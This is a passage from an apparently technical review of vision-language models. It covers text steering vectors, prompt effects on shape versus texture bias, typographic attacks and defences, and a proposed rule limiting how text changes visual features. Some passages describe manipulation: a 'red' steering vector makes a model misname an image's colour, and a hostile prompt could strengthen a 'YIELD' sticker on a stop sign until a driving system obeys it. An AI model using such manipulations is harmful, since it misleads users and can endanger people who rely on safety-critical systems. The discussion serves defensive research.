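The second premise is true, but keeping text out of the features gives less protection than it seems to. False text can still override a correct image token, although the policy preserves a correct copy that a probe or a second question can still use. Wrong text inside an encoder may also do limited damage. When SteerViT received a phrase for the wrong object, it found the right one in about 48 per cent of cases, slightly more often than DINOv2 without text. An attacker's phrases might do more damage,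 though, because Ruthardt and colleagues chose theirs at random.

Reuse is the most practical of the three points. For 20 questions about one photograph, an ordinary encoder needs one pass, but an encoder that takes each question as input needs 20. The caching studies found that reusing stored image tokens reduces accuracy only slightly for most questions about one image. A causal model already allows this reuse when the image comes before the question in the prompt.

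### Steering the answer instead of the image

Preventing text from shaping visual features would be a poor policy if it stopped users from directing what a model looks for. Two studies suggest that users can still do much of this directing after the visual features are computed.

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026) took steering vectors from language models that had never processed an image and added them to VLMs built on those models. For spatial relations, they collected sentences with words such as "left" or "above". They computed the vector by taking the average internal vector for those words and subtracting the average for the other words in the same sentences, a method they call mean shift. They used 500 to 600 questions to choose which layer to steer and how strongly, then tested on 150 others.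 The table shows accuracy on the spatial questions when they added the vector to different tokens.

| Model | Unchanged | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

The largest gain was 7.3 points, or 11 answers out of 150. In all three models, changing the text tokens helped more than changing the image tokens. For the two PaliGemma2 models, this doesn't rule out recoding, because their image tokens can attend to the changed text in later layers. Idefics3 has a causal mask, so its image tokens can't attend to text that comes after them. If the image came first, as is usual, Idefics3 gained 6.7 points from the changed text tokens without any change to its image tokens.

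Counting improved less, by at most 3.3 points, or five more correct answers. The abstract attributes this gain to mean shift, but the results table in Gan and colleagues' 2025 version lists it under vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits internal vectors into many features. Mean shift improved counting by at most 2.7 points.

The same vectors worked on tests for which Gan and colleagues had not tuned the layer or strength. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, mean shift raised Idefics3's counting accuracy from 59.8 to 94.0 per cent. On the harder Super-CLEVR, accuracy rose only from 66.5 to 68.5 per cent. The unchanged model had done worse on the easier test, so the vector may have corrected some simple fault in how Idefics3 handled CLEVR. Across five such tests and three models, mean shift added 7.6 points on average, while the best of 30 written prompts added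 1.0. The main comparisons don't include random vectors, which would show how much of the gain comes from the vector's direction.

The gains suggest that the models had visual information they were not using well, since a vector for counting does not contain the number of objects in a picture. But Gan and colleagues also showed that the same operation can make a model misdescribe an image. They gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange picture and added a direction for "red", taken from a text-only model, to the image tokens. As they increased its strength, the model's most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

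Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, asked how far ordinary prompts can change which visual cue decides the answer. They used 1,200 pictures in which the shape and the surface belong to different things, such as an elephant with the texture of bottles. Their measure was

shape bias = answers that match the shape / answers that match the shape or the texture

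Ten human subjects had an average shape bias of 96 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for ResNet-50, an older image classifier. Most VLMs scored between 53 and 74 per cent when they chose from a list of answers. Prompts that stressed texture or shape moved the bias to as low as 49 per cent and as high as 72 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. In InternVL-Chat 1.1, the bias varied by 23.3 points. An automatic search used the test pictures to find some of these prompts, so the results indicate what is possible rather than what a user would get at the first attempt.

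The vision encoders received no prompt, so the change must have happened after the encoding stage. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the encoder keeps both the shape and texture cues and that the language model selects one. In the three models where they could measure it, the language model almost always gave nearly all the probability to one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the shape and the texture were the top two answers in only 17.7 per cent of cases.

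Prompts therefore influence the model without changing the encoder's output, but only to a limited extent. Instructions also have a limited effect on people, whose shape bias fell only to about 70 per cent when experimenters asked them to name the texture and ignore the shape.

### What a model loses if it cannot read

Words in an image can still mislead a model, whether or not the prompt is allowed to shape its visual features. Defences such as Dyslexify reduce this risk, but they cannot distinguish misleading labels from useful ones.

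The loss of reading ability that Hufe and colleagues found in ViT-L also appears in the other four CLIP models. Accuracy at choosing from a list the word shown in a picture fell by about 8 to 30 percentage points across all five models and two list lengths. With the shorter list, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent and ViT-H's from 63.5 to 51.3. A model with this defence could still recognise a stop sign by its colour and eight sides, but it might not be able to tell "no parking" from "no parking on Sundays", and it would be nearly useless for reading invoices.

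Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the risk from manipulated text outweighs the benefit of reading text. Photographs of skin lesions are a reasonable case, because a label on the skin rarely helps diagnosis. X-rays are a less clear case, because many carry a printed "R" that marks the patient's right side, and a radiologist needs to know which lung is which.

A model may be able to resist typographic attacks better without losing its ability to read. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 photographs of real typographic attacks and found that large VLMs are still vulnerable, especially those with vulnerable vision encoders. But VLMs with larger language models were less vulnerable and better at understanding the written text. *Steering Vision at Scale* (Materzyńska, 2025) separates what CLIP encodes about objects from what it encodes about written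 words. A system could then ignore the words when classifying an object and still use them when someone asks what a label says.

### A middle position: changing emphasis but not content

A compromise would let text change how strongly the image's vectors encode something, but not whether they encode it as present. In FiLM, the text could set the scale γ, within limits, but not the shift β. None of the systems described here enforces this proposed rule, so the four cases below are thought experiments.

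To make the rule testable, suppose a probe gives each property of the image a strength, and a property counts as present if its strength is at least 1. The model processes the image first without text, then with text. The strengths may differ between the two runs, but the same properties must count as present in both.

Suppose the prompt gives a true hint by saying "The square is blue" about a blue square. Without text, blue has a strength of 5, and the hint raises it to 6. The rule allows this, and the effect resembles the stronger colours that Song and colleagues measured. But now suppose the picture shows a dark road with a distant truck, and the truck's strength is only 0.8. A prompt that mentions the truck could raise this to 1.2, which would help the model but break the rule. Making an exception for true hints doesn't work, because a bush that looks slightly like a truck might also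 score 0.8, and the image's vectors contain nothing that distinguishes the true hint from the false one. The rule therefore gives up some of the benefit of text when the image is hardest to interpret.

A prompt might contain the false hint "The square is red" when the square is blue. If red has a strength of 0 in the visual features, multiplying it by any γ leaves it at 0, so the hint cannot add red to them. It could still hide the blue by reducing its strength from 5 to 0.5 with a γ of 0.1, which is why γ needs a lower limit. Strengthening one feature can also weaken others, because transformers rescale their vectors between steps. If the text changes a vector from (3, 4) to (6, 4) and the network scales it back to its original length of 5, the result is about (4.2, 2.8). The second feature loses almost a third of its strength even though the text did not change it directly. The rule also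 does not prevent the text from overriding the image, since the language model may answer "red" from the prompt alone.

**A question about an absent object.** A user asks "What colour is the dog's collar?" about a picture without a dog. The rule requires the dog's strength to stay below 1. SteerViT's training gives it no reason to behave this way. It minimises

loss = −(y₁ log p₁ + y₂ log p₂ + … )

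where y is the share of each patch that the described object covers and p is the model's prediction. A softmax makes the predictions add up to 1, so the model always has to place the object somewhere. If the object is absent, every y is 0, and the loss is 0 whatever the model predicts. Such an example would teach it nothing. A separate yes-or-no prediction for each patch, trained partly on phrases that match nothing in the image, would let the model answer "nowhere".

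The mark that Song and colleagues found on the referent is harder to classify. It records that the question is about that object, which doesn't misrepresent the image, so the rule seems to allow it. Yet adding the mark to the wrong object made models miscount, so a feature can cause a wrong answer even if it describes nothing incorrectly.

Suppose someone has put a sticker with the word "YIELD" on a stop sign. The rule that a prompt must not make anything appear or disappear keeps both the sign and the sticker in the model's representation, whereas a model that ignored writing would lose the sticker. A question about the type of sign could strengthen the shape, the colour and the word "STOP", and a question about the sticker could strengthen "YIELD". This works if the user is honest, but a hostile prompt could follow the rule and still strengthen the sticker until a driving system treats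 it as the instruction.

The elephant with the texture of bottles presents the same difficulty. When two things in the image support different answers, emphasis can determine which answer the model gives, and a rule about presence doesn't prevent that. The driving system must represent that the sticker is not part of the official sign, which is a relation between the two objects that a list of what is present doesn't include.

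The simplest way to enforce the rule would be to keep the text-free vectors and compare the probe's readings before and after the text is added. If the reading for a property crossed the threshold, the system could use the text-free version or request a second check. Storing both versions would double the memory for image tokens, and the comparison would catch changes only in properties that someone had trained a probe to detect.
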